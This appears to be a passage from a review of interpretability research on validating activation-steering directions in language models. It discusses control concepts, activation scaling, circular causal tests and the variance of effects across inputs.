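A control concept makes the test more specific. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that a direction for Paris make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, that the Tokyo direction do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. It also scales the added vector to the typical size of each model's activations, since the same $\alpha$ can be small relative to one model's activations and large relative to another's.

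Causal tests can be circular too. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question from the activations that had led to the correct answer when inserted. Rotating Llama's activation to that direction raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%. But they used the correct answers to choose the activations, so each direction may simply contain the answer to its own question. When they averaged the directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, so there was no sign of a general direction for solving the task.

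The size of a causal effect also varies between inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 exactly and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. If a direction's effect varied as much, an estimate from a single prompt could easily be off by half. Averaging over 25 independent inputs would reduce the standard error to 10% of the mean effect.
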